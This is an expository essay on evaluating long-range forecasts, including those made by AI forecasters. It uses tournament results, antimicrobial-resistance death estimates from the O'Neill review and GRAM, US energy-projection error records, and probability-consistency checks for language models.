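The study also shows how people go wrong when they stretch a short-range probability over a longer period. If the risk in each period is *f*, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

If the risk stays the same from one period to the next, a 20% risk over five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula implies. An AI system can easily do the calculation, but the result would not hold if a break in the trend changed the risk.

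The 1997 group also estimated the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat. For the next 25 years, the weapons specialists gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. For the next 100 years, the averages were 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate does not narrow the range for 2097. A single event could also have reversed the 25-year ranking. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the Brier scores would have been 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others.

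Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated their curves beyond 25 years. The weapons specialists' forecasts would still beat always saying 50% at a horizon of a century, while the border forecasts would sink to that level soon after 50 years. But always saying 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events. On nuclear weapons, even always predicting "no change" had less than half its error score at 25 years. The curves are also based on only three horizons, and extending them requires assuming that the world will keep changing as it did before 2022.

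### Short-run accuracy and estimates for 2100

A larger test is under way in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* sets out the plan to compare participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050. The organisers want to know whether the people who are most accurate over two years are also the most accurate over eight or 28.

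The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though there is only weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving measures or unlikely events that didn't happen. An AI that forecasts energy use or resistance will also find it hard to beat a forecast that the current trend continues.

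The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants gave different estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so knowing who had been most accurate does not help a reader choose between the high and low estimates.

Short-run accuracy may still be useful over decades. The outcomes for 2100 are unknown, so the comparison shows only whether more accurate people hold different opinions than less accurate people. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of each person's accuracy, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The questions for 2030 will be a better test, because they will show whether the same people do well twice.

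Some evidence suggests that long-range estimates depend on something other than forecasting skill. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They suspect that people look harder for confirming evidence when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. That is plausible, but two people can also agree about the next three years and honestly disagree about the next eighty.

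Groups with good records disagree too. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) points out that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected a greater transformation from AI than the institute's forecasters did. Whoever chooses the group therefore has a large influence on the answer.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the long-range forecasts from one tournament to opinion polls. A question's wording can matter as much as it does in a poll. A reader of the XPT report noticed that the public estimated the chance of extinction to be about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to such numbers, but nobody had tested them.

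A 2022 Metaculus tournament comes closer to the slow problems in question. It covered 30 measures published by the website Our World in Data, including population, carbon emissions and energy use per person. Forecasters gave values for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, so the same people answered the same question at horizons from about one year to a hundred. Metaculus collected answers from its public users and, separately, from a small group of professionals.

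The earliest forecasts of slow-changing measures were good. The professionals' median for energy use in 2023 was 21,200 kilowatt-hours per person, and the Energy Institute's total for that year implies about 21,300. For objects launched into space in 2025, their median was 4,300, and the count was 4,510. Their worst miss was on the computing power used to train the largest AI model. Their median for 2025 was 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, while Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 17 times as much. They also overestimated the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2025 by more than a factor of two. These comparisons use only the medians, and a proper score would use the full ranges.

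Forecasting that energy use will hardly change in a year takes little skill, so these results are mostly evidence that the measures move slowly. The forecasts for 2032 will be more informative, because by then any change in trend will have had a decade to become visible.

### The underestimates of AI progress

AI progress is the best-documented recent case of forecasters missing a change of pace. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In the XPT three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Participants also underestimated AI on three standard tests:

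| Outcome by the time of resolution | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One explanation is that forecasters often start from a base rate, which makes their forecasts too low whenever progress speeds up. The forecasts of spending on AI training in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* fit this explanation. Superforecasters expected spending to grow 6.4% to 11% a year, which would be normal in many industries. Epoch used a range of 34% to 91%. Over ten years, spending nearly triples at 11% a year and grows almost 19-fold at 34%. An error in the growth rate that hardly matters over a few months can therefore make a forecast for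 2050 badly wrong.

The arithmetic gives some support to the other explanation, that these misses were really one error. If the four results in the table had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But faster progress across AI would make all four more likely. If they always happened together, the joint chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Those chances fit ordinary bad luck, or one bad assumption, better than four separate failures.

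One bad assumption in 2022 can't explain later misses, though, because forecasters had seen the earlier results by then. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute later estimated when AI would beat the benchmark's superforecasters. The median estimate was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. AI had probably matched the benchmark's superforecasters by July 2026. It has no clear lead yet, so 2028 may still be right, but 2030 and 2033 look late.

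Some forecasters have been more accurate. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast for the best score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high on a programming test (88%, against 80.9%). They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern about AI.

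Many of these people followed AI closely, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected such machines later did about equally well, so a belief in fast progress doesn't seem to explain the group's accuracy. The shorter horizon may be a better explanation. The respondents were forecasting one year ahead from recent scores, whereas the XPT's participants had to forecast three years ahead from before the release of ChatGPT.

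The XPT's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The forecasters had no way to tell which trends were about to change, and expecting more change on every question would have made some of their forecasts worse.

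The dispute about correlated errors matters beyond AI. If every forecast of electricity demand is based on the same estimate of data-centre growth, an error in that estimate will affect them all, and a good record on fifty such questions may reflect one lucky guess. The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If the method is at fault, forecasters should rely less on base rates in fast-changing fields. If they made one shared error, they should widen their ranges and stop treating related questions as independent.

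### What AI forecasters have had time to show

AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to repeat the human studies on them. Even a forecast that GPT-4 made on the day of its release, in March 2023, would be only three and a half years old. ForecastBench asks its dataset questions at fixed horizons from a week to ten years. Its first round was in July 2024, so one-year forecasts began to resolve in July 2025, and three-year forecasts can't resolve before July 2027. The overall score combines the horizons, which hides any decline in accuracy from one to the next.

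There is some indirect evidence that accuracy declines over longer periods, since most of the models that Zhang and Stadie tested did worse as their knowledge went out of date. Search can correct some of that by supplying recent news, but it can't supply news from future decades. AI systems have also underestimated AI progress, as people have, perhaps because they learn from human-written text and, like people, often start from a base rate.

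Better models may not extend the horizon much. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* asks whether the best humans are already near a limit on how predictable the world is. If they are, AI will level off at or slightly above them; otherwise it may go far beyond them. The answer could well differ by horizon. An AI system that reads every hospital report might estimate the trend in resistance better than any person, and might notice a break in it sooner. But in the random walk example, 24 of the 25 yearly changes have not happened yet, so the system cannot learn them from reports.

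Developers could learn more by having AI systems answer the XPT's questions for 2030 and 2050, which are still open and have recorded human forecasts. The systems would have four more years of news than the people who answered in 2022, so the comparison would be fairer if new human forecasters answered at the same time. ForecastBench's results at one week, one month and one year could also show how quickly each system loses its lead over forecasts that assume no change or extend the trend. People would have little reason to consult a system about 2050 if it had no lead left after a year. A system that kept its lead would deserve more attention, though results from a year in which the trend held can't show how well it would forecast if the trend broke.

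## What can be scored in antimicrobial resistance and energy use

American utilities meter the electricity they sell, so anyone who forecast their 2025 sales ten years ago can now check the forecast against recorded sales. There is no such record of deaths from drug resistance in 2025. A doctor usually can't tell whether a patient who died of a resistant infection would have survived a treatable one, and in many countries nobody tests most infections for resistance. Researchers estimate these deaths with statistical models, and the estimate for a given year changes when the models do. Anyone who scores a forecast of resistance deaths is therefore comparing it with a modeled estimate rather than a count.

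Researchers count deaths from resistance in two ways. Suppose 100 patients have a resistant infection and 30 die, but only 20 would have died if the bacteria had been treatable. The ten extra deaths are attributable to resistance. All 30 are associated with it, because the comparison here is with no infection at all. For 2021, the leading estimate is 1.14 million attributable deaths worldwide and 4.71 million associated ones.

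### Where the figure of 10 million came from

The best-known forecast in the field comes from a review that the British government commissioned from Jim O'Neill, whose team published its first report in 2014. According to National Geographic, the review estimated that antimicrobial resistance was then killing more than 700,000 people a year and predicted that it would kill 10 million a year by 2050 unless the world slowed or reversed it.

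RAND Europe and KPMG did the modelling. Chemistry World's *UK report says resistance will cost global economy $100 trillion* lists the diseases they covered: infections with three common bacteria, plus HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. RAND Europe modelled what would happen if all of these became fully resistant within 15 years while infection rates held steady. KPMG assumed a smaller rise in resistance but twice as many infections, and the 10 million figure comes from its model.

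*Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance* (De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth, 2016) found weaknesses at every step of KPMG's calculation for the three bacteria. KPMG started with bloodstream infections that European hospitals had reported to the surveillance network EARS-Net. Large specialist hospitals are much more likely to take part than small ones, yet KPMG applied their infection rates to whole countries. For countries outside the network, KPMG multiplied the European average by each country's population.

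KPMG then multiplied the number of infections by the share that were resistant. The measured share depends heavily on which patients doctors test. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000 bloodstream infections are resistant. If doctors test every patient, they will find a share of 10%. If they test only the 200 sickest, and these include all 100 resistant cases, they will find a share of 50%, and KPMG's method will give 500 resistant infections instead of 100. Poor countries often test few patients, so this method tends to overstate their number of resistant infections.

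Bloodstream infections are only a small part of the total, so KPMG next estimated resistant infections of the lungs, urinary tract and surgical wounds, using fixed ratios from an earlier European report. De Kraker and colleagues traced the ratios to two small studies with data from 1999 and 2002. One, in Brooklyn, included 12 bloodstream infections with resistant *Klebsiella*, and the other, at a single centre in Spain, included four with resistant *Staphylococcus*.

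The risk of death per infection came from the same European report, which gave values between 0.2% and 30% without explaining how it derived them. The underlying studies had biases in both directions. Patients have to survive in hospital for some time before they can catch an infection there, and ignoring this makes infections look less deadly than they are. Ignoring patients who go home alive can make infections look deadlier than they are.

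Finally, KPMG had to assume how resistance and infections would change. The 10 million figure seems to come from a scenario in which resistance rises by 40 percentage points early on and then stays level until 2050, while infections double. (Chemistry World described resistance as rising to 40%, but a bacterium that is now 10% resistant would reach 50% if resistance rose by 40 percentage points.) According to de Kraker and colleagues, no data supported this or any of the other scenarios. All the scenarios also kept the risk of dying from an infection constant, although deaths from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, had been falling as hospital care improved.

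De Kraker and colleagues agreed that resistance was a serious and probably growing problem. They objected that the review gave an exact number with no interval and without independent peer review, and that people then repeated the number without the caveats. The review had called its figures "broad brush estimates" that academics were expected to improve.

Even a careful version of this number would have been a projection, so two million deaths in 2050 would not prove it wrong. Its assumptions are easier to check, since hospital records can show whether resistance jumped by 40 points.

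### The forecast in The Lancet

In 2024 the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project published a more careful forecast in *The Lancet*. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* forecasts 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050 (95% interval 1.56 to 2.26 million) and 8.22 million associated deaths (6.85 to 9.65 million). It forecasts a total of 39.1 million attributable deaths from 2025 to 2050.

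The 8.22 million doesn't support O'Neill's 10 million, because KPMG had tried to count the extra deaths caused by resistance, and GRAM's figure for those is less than a fifth of O'Neill's. The two forecasts also aren't strictly comparable, because GRAM's covers only bacteria, while the review also included HIV and malaria.

The GRAM researchers started with existing forecasts of how many people will die from each of 19 groups of causes, by age, sex and place. They then forecast the fraction of deaths in each group that would be attributable to resistance, and multiplied the two to get the number of attributable deaths. To forecast the fractions, they used 12 versions of a model, some of which continue the average yearly rate of change while others fit a smooth curve to past data. They tested how well each version predicted data that had not been used to fit it, and used the results to weight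 the versions when averaging them. To get the number of associated deaths, they assumed that the ratio of associated to attributable deaths in each group would stay at its 2021 level.

The tests on unseen data improve on the 2014 review, and the researchers used them to help decide how much to trust each of the 12 versions. They also checked most of the models behind their estimates for past years, such as those for sepsis and for the share of resistant bacteria. But a model that fills in a missing hospital's results for 2015 well may still predict 2050 poorly. A more informative test would be to make the whole forecast using only data up to 2000 and see how close it comes to 2021.

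Most of the predicted rise comes from population growth and ageing. The GRAM researchers expect attributable deaths per 100,000 people to rise from 14.2 in 2022 to 20.4 in 2050, but to fall to 12.4 after adjusting for age. They forecast that deaths will halve among children under five and rise by 146% among people aged 70 and over. An AI forecaster could therefore get the direction right using only the United Nations' population tables.

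The past shows how many forces affect the total. The researchers estimated what drove the change in associated deaths between 1990 and 2019:

| Cause of change | Effect on yearly deaths |
|---|---|
| Population growth | +1,740,000 |
| Ageing | +792,000 |
| Change in the death rate from sepsis | −3,090,000 |
| Change in the types of infection | −181,000 |
| Change in the bacteria responsible | +227,000 |
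| Greater resistance | +675,000 |
| Net change | +163,000 |

The net change is small because large effects nearly cancelled each other out. If the improvement in sepsis had been 10% smaller, the increase in deaths would have been about 472,000, almost three times as large. A forecaster could therefore predict resistance perfectly and still make a large error in predicting deaths.

The GRAM researchers describe their main scenario as a probabilistic forecast of the most likely future, so in principle it can be scored. They also published two projections based on assumptions they chose, such as halving the burden from Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli*, by 2036. If drug companies regularly release new antibiotics against these bacteria, the world could avoid 11.1 million resistance deaths by 2050. Better hospital care and access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million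 deaths, including deaths unrelated to resistance.

### A death count that changes with each edition

To see why the true number of deaths is so uncertain, it helps to follow the calculation for a single cause of death. The figures here are invented. A country records 100,000 deaths, and models estimate that 20% involved sepsis, that 30% of those began in the lungs, and that one particular bacterium was responsible for 25% of the lung cases. That leaves 1,500 deaths. The last step is to estimate the fraction attributable to resistance. If a share *r* of infections is resistant, and a resistant infection is *k* times as likely to kill as a treatable one, the standard formula for the fraction is

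*r*(*k* − 1) ÷ (1 + *r*(*k* − 1)).

With *r* = 30% and *k* = 1.5, the fraction is 13%, or about 196 deaths. If *k* is 1.3, the fraction is 8.3%, or about 124 deaths. This modest change in *k* reduces the estimate by more than a third. Because data are scarce, the GRAM researchers assumed that *k* was the same in every country and at every age.

Several other inputs are also based on little data. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* draws on 520 million records, but its models of how often deaths involve sepsis use data from only 23 of 204 countries and territories. For western Africa, these models use 409 deaths from two of the region's 19 countries, all from 2010 or later. Yet western Africa is one of five regions where the researchers estimate that annual deaths attributable to resistance rose by more than 10,000 between 1990 and 2021.

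Estimates for past years can therefore change. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), the project's previous edition, covered 23 microbes and 88 microbe-drug combinations, and put attributable deaths in 2019 at 1.27 million. The 2024 edition covered 22 microbes and 84 combinations, used more data and better models, and put the figure for the same year at 1.20 million. This revision of 70,000 deaths is nearly half the increase that the researchers forecast from 2022 to 2030.

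A revision like this can decide whether the world meets a target. A series of articles in The Lancet proposed cutting resistance deaths by 10% between 2019 and 2030. For attributable deaths, a 10% cut from the older figure of 1.27 million gives a target of 1.143 million. The latest estimate for 2021 is 1.14 million, so the world would seem to have met the target nine years early. Measured from the revised figure of 1.20 million, the target is 1.08 million and the world was only halfway there. (Part of the fall was probably temporary, because other infections declined during the pandemic.)

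The intervals around the estimates are also wide. For 2021, the 95% interval runs from 1.00 to 1.28 million, and its upper end equals the central forecast for 2030. The errors in different years are probably related, so the trend may be clearer than this comparison implies. But a forecast of no change until 2030 might still be hard to prove wrong.

Someone could still write a question with a definite answer, such as "How many attributable deaths will the first GRAM edition that covers 2030 report for that year?" An AI forecaster could do well on it by anticipating how the researchers will change their models. That skill may be useful, but it is different from predicting how many people will die.

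### Indicators that can be scored

The share of bacteria that resist a drug is easier to observe, since a laboratory tests each sample and reports the result. The World Health Organization collects these results from over 100 countries. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. This number is a poor choice for a forecasting question because, according to the same source, 48% of countries reported nothing that year, and about half of those that did report lacked the systems to produce reliable data.

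The worldwide share can therefore change just because more countries join. If 100 countries report an average of 16%, and another 50 join with an average of 30% and the same number of samples per country, the combined figure rises to about 21% even though resistance has not risen in any country. A good forecasting question has to fix the list of countries in advance.

Changes in testing can also distort a national share. The problem that de Kraker and colleagues described, in which doctors test only the sickest patients, is smaller where hospitals test routinely. The researchers recommend counting resistant infections per day that patients spend in hospital, since this rate doesn't rise just because doctors test fewer patients with treatable infections. Few countries have such data. Laboratories also follow different guidelines on when to call a bacterium resistant, and a new guideline can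 change the share abruptly. The GRAM researchers had the underlying measurements for only a third of their laboratory datasets and had to adjust the others.

Antibiotic sales are the closest equivalent in this field to metered electricity use, because companies and health agencies count packages or doses. But a forecaster can correctly predict a rise in sales without knowing whether it is good or bad. Higher sales may mean that doctors are prescribing antibiotics for colds, which encourages resistance, or that children with pneumonia are finally getting treatment.

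Resistance shares have a similar drawback, because they can rise while deaths fall. In children under five, the estimated number of deaths associated with resistance fell by 63% between 1990 and 2021, largely thanks to vaccines, clean water and sanitation. Over the same period, the proportion of their sepsis deaths that involved resistant bacteria rose slightly, to 31%. A good record on resistance shares would therefore support trust in an AI system's forecasts of how bacteria are changing, but to forecast deaths, users would also need forecasts of hospital care, vaccination and ageing.

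### How wrong energy projections have been

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes projections of American energy production, use and prices in its Annual Energy Outlook. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the main projections in editions since 1994 with what happened, although the comparison for sources of electricity starts with the 2007 edition.

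| US quantity | Average error | Projections that were too high | Spread of errors at 1 year | At 5 years | At 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Coal use | 36.0% | 80% | 5.3% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 32% | 6.3% | 16.0% | 21.2% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
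| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% | 11.5% | 22.8% | 15.0% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% | 12.3% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The average error ignores direction and mixes short and long horizons. The spread is the standard deviation of the errors at one horizon. Horizons are counted from the first projected year, usually the year before publication. For electricity sales, the spread grows more than fivefold between the one-year and ten-year horizons. In a random walk it would only triple, so the errors probably come from a wrong trend as well as chance.

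The spread measures only how much the errors differ from one another, so the shrinking spread in the solar row doesn't mean that the errors shrank with time. If three projections are too low by 80%, 85% and 90%, the spread is only about 5 points, although the average miss is 85%. EIA's solar projections were mostly too low, and a user who took the 6% spread as a margin of error would have been badly misled. Percentage errors also become misleading when a quantity approaches zero. The average error for net petroleum imports was 488%, because the United States went from being a net importer to a net exporter.

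Energy use was easier to project than prices or trade because people keep cars, furnaces and factory machines for many years. The projections still clearly tended to be too high. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) shows that total use stayed fairly flat from the mid-2000s, although successive editions projected growth. Later efficiency rules, the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and a shift towards industries that need less energy all contributed to use falling below the projections.

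Some of the other errors had a common cause. New drilling methods made gas from shale rock cheap after about 2008. Gas production rose faster than projected, and coal use fell faster than projected as power companies replaced coal with gas. In some years, gas production exceeded even EIA's scenario for unusually abundant supply. Missing this one change caused errors in the projections for several fuels, much as one misjudgment about AI may have caused errors in several forecasts in the extinction tournament.

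EIA's standard reply to criticism of these errors is that its projections show what "might happen" under given assumptions, in the words of the 2008 *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*. The wording is "would happen" in the 2022 review and "could happen" in the 2026 review. The main scenario assumes that current laws stay as they are, so tax credits for wind and solar expire on schedule. Congress extended the credits several times, which is partly why EIA's projections were too low.

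This defence is fair for solar tax credits but weaker for shale gas, which was mainly a surprise about technology. One way to separate errors in the assumptions from errors in the model would be to rerun the old model with the laws, oil prices and economic growth that actually occurred. Any remaining error would come from the model itself. Without such a test, the defence can excuse almost any error, because some assumption always turns out to be false.

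### Ranges built from past errors

Many people use EIA's projections as forecasts and want to know how far off they might be. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested a simple method that assumes future errors will be about as large as past ones. To put a range around a projection for ten years ahead, they collect the errors of earlier projections made ten years ahead, calculate their spread and draw a bell curve with that spread, centered on the new projection.

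For example, if EIA projects electricity sales of 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in ten years, the spread of 8.6% is 344 TWh. An 80% range extends 1.28 times that far in each direction, from about 3,560 to 4,440 TWh.

To test their method, Kaack and colleagues used errors up to 2002 to put ranges around EIA's later projections of 18 quantities. They then compared the ranges with what happened between 2002 and 2015, using the continuous ranked probability score. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. For a forecast of a single number, the score is the size of the miss, and for a range, it is lower when most of the probability is close to the outcome. The bell curve based on past errors did best for nine of the 18 quantities.

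EIA also publishes high and low scenarios. Readers can easily mistake these for the limits of what is likely, though EIA never claimed that they covered a particular share of possible outcomes. On average, only 14% of the actual values fell between them. For each of the 18 quantities, the best method based on past data did significantly better than the scenarios.

The central projections did poorly too. A forecast of no change was more accurate than EIA's projection for 10 of the 18 quantities, including electricity sales. A straight line through the last seven years did significantly better than EIA on eight, although Kaack and colleagues chose seven years because that window worked best in the test period. They point out that the decade suited a no-change forecast because several long-standing trends had just ended, though such a forecast would have been a bad baseline for solar power.

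Kaack and colleagues tried to correct projections that are usually too high by subtracting the typical past error. This made the forecast worse for most quantities, because the bias in one period didn't predict the bias in the next. Users of AI forecasters may face the same problem if they try to correct a system's long-range forecasts using its errors from a few years.

AI forecasters don't have any ten-year errors to build a range from. Another method that Kaack and colleagues tested uses the history of the quantity itself instead. For electricity sales, for example, it takes the spread of the changes over every past ten-year period. For many quantities, this did almost as well as using past errors. It also works for resistance shares in countries with long records. If an AI forecaster gives a much narrower range than the historical spread, its users should ask what evidence justifies the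 difference.

The same comparison suggests that GRAM's interval for resistance deaths may be too narrow. Its 95% interval for 2050 extends about 18% either side of the central estimate. EIA's past errors imply a 95% range of about 24% either side for American electricity sales after only 15 years, even though utilities meter those sales. Deaths among the old may be more predictable than electricity sales, because most of the people who will be over 70 in 2050 are already adults. But GRAM's interval reflects uncertainty within its models, and the history of energy projections suggests that surprises often come from factors the models leave out.

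### Solar panels and data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the same mistake about solar power on a world scale. For more than a decade, its main scenarios showed yearly installations levelling off or growing slowly. Installations kept rising, so each new edition started from a higher level, then showed the same slowdown. The IEA also replies that its scenarios are not forecasts and that they depend on the policies governments have adopted or announced. That explains the early underestimates better than the later ones, because a forecaster who has seen governments repeatedly extend their support and panels repeatedly get cheaper should expect some more of both.

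Forecasts of electricity use by data centres, the buildings full of computers that run websites and AI systems, have instead been too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that half of the American electricity supply could be powering the digital economy within ten years. In 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity. Eric Masanet and colleagues later estimated that the world's data centres did about six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity, because equipment had become much more efficient.

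That period of flat demand has ended. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, up 17%. It projects about 945 TWh for 2030, or growth of about 14% a year from 2025. If growth stayed at 17%, the total would be nearly 1,060 TWh. A forecaster who learned only from the years before 2018 would underestimate demand. Extending the 2025 growth rate, however, assumes that the supply of chips, money and power stations will keep up.

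Data centres' energy use is also unusually hard to measure. Ireland publishes metered figures, but few other countries do, so the worldwide totals are estimates that the IEA may revise. This makes the totals more like figures for resistance deaths than figures for electricity sales.

AI forecasters in the Metaculus contests have answered questions about a disease outbreak and fuel prices. In EIA's forecasts one year ahead, the spread of errors is about 23% for the oil price but 1.6% for electricity sales, so a system could do well on prices and still be too imprecise to improve on a forecast of "no change" for electricity. Power companies use machine learning to predict tomorrow's demand, and some hospitals use it to choose a patient's antibiotic. These are statistical tools trained for one task, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well a language model can research and answer a question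 about 2050.

### Two questions to ask now

The following questions would test an AI forecaster on each subject. For both, it should give a central estimate and an 80% range.

| | Resistance | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Question | In each country that now reports to EARS-Net, what percentage of *E. coli* from bloodstream infections will resist third-generation cephalosporins in 2030? | How much electricity will American suppliers sell to final customers in 2030? |
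| Source | The annual EARS-Net figures from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control | EIA's Monthly Energy Review |
| Resolution rule | The first figure published for 2030 counts, and later revisions don't. Countries with fewer than 500 tested samples drop out. | The total for 2030 in the December 2031 edition counts. It excludes electricity that companies generate for their own use. |
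| Baselines | The latest figure published before the forecast; a straight line through the last five years | The latest full-year total; a straight line through the last seven years; EIA's latest main projection |
| Forecast due | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Resolves | When the figures appear, or void after 31 December 2032 | 31 December 2031 |

Third-generation cephalosporins are common hospital antibiotics, and resistance to them in *E. coli* was one of the problems KPMG modelled. The minimum of 500 samples limits the effect of chance. If the true resistant share is 15%, the share among 500 samples will typically be off by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for 100 samples. An error of 1.6 points could still hide several years of slow change.

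A system that beats both baselines for most countries can find information in hospital reports, prescribing data or travel patterns that the trend doesn't contain. This result would apply to Europe, where hospitals test a lot. Southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have far more deaths from resistance, but many of their countries have data too poor to test whether a system can do this there.

The resistance question can also produce a quick first result, because the European centre usually publishes each year's figures late in the following year. An AI forecaster can predict them after the infections have happened but before anyone outside the surveillance system has seen the totals. This tests research rather than foresight, but failing it would be a bad sign.

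For electricity, EIA's past errors provide a standard for judging a forecast's range as well as its central estimate. If the latest projections begin with 2025, then 2030 is five years out. EIA's past errors at that distance have a spread of 4.6%, so an 80% range extends about 5.9% either side. A forecaster with insight into data centres should be able to give a narrower range that still contains the outcome. The "no change" baseline won most of the time when demand was flat, but data centres may now make it easy to beat, so the question also needs the other two baselines.

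The electricity rule's exclusion of power that companies generate for themselves matters more than it used to, because some technology companies are building their own gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. The sales total omits that electricity, so a forecaster could be right about the growth of AI and still overestimate sales. Including it would measure demand better, but the baseline range comes from the long record of EIA's errors, which covers only sales.

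## Checks that do not need an outcome

Users can find some faults in an AI forecaster without waiting five years for the electricity question above to resolve, or about 25 years for a forecast for 2050. They can check whether it contradicts itself, whether it agrees with experts and responds to evidence, how well it predicts other forecasters' forecasts, and how well it does in a simulated world that researchers can run forward immediately. Some failures are reason enough to reject a forecast, but even together these checks can't show that a forecast for 2050 is accurate.

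### Contradictions

Suppose a health ministry asks AI forecasters about two events. In event A, regulators approve a new type of antibiotic against *E. coli* by 2035. In event B, the share of *E. coli* infections that resist standard drugs is lower in 2035 than today. The forecasts below are invented.

| Question | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 40% | 40% | 90% |
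| A does not happen | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| B happens | 25% | 26% | 77% |
| B happens, given A | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| A and B both happen | 30% | 20% | 72% |

Forecaster 1 breaks three rules of probability. The negation rule requires the chances of A and "not A" to add up to 100%, and here they add up to 110%. Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" can't be more likely than B alone, because B happens whenever both do, yet the forecasts are 30% and 25%. (Nor can it be less likely than the two separate probabilities added together minus 100%.) The conditional rule is

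P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

The left side is 40% × 50% = 20%, but the forecast for the right side is 30%.

Anyone who traded at these probabilities would lose money. A bettor could sell Forecaster 1 one ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if regulators approve the drug, and another for 70 cents that pays $1 if they don't. The bettor would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure of inconsistency. They imagine an automated market that starts with the forecaster's probabilities as its prices. A bettor who moves the price of an event from *p* to *q* earns ln(*q* ÷ *p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. For an event with probability *a* and its negation with probability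 *b*, this is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

If the forecasts are 40% for an event and 70% for its negation, the bettor moves the prices to about 34.8% and 65.2% and gains 0.011 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a gain of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the gain from forecasts of 50% and 60%. Forecasts of 50% and 51% yield only 0.0001, so small random differences between runs hardly matter. When the two forecasts add up to ten points more or less than 100%, the gain is larger near the extremes, and forecasts of 89% and 1% yield 0.057.

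They tested eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on ten such rules. A language model wrote the related questions, and the model being tested answered each one separately. The original questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles and had all resolved by late August 2024, so the researchers could compare each model's inconsistency with its Brier score.

| Rule | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | News questions |
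|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
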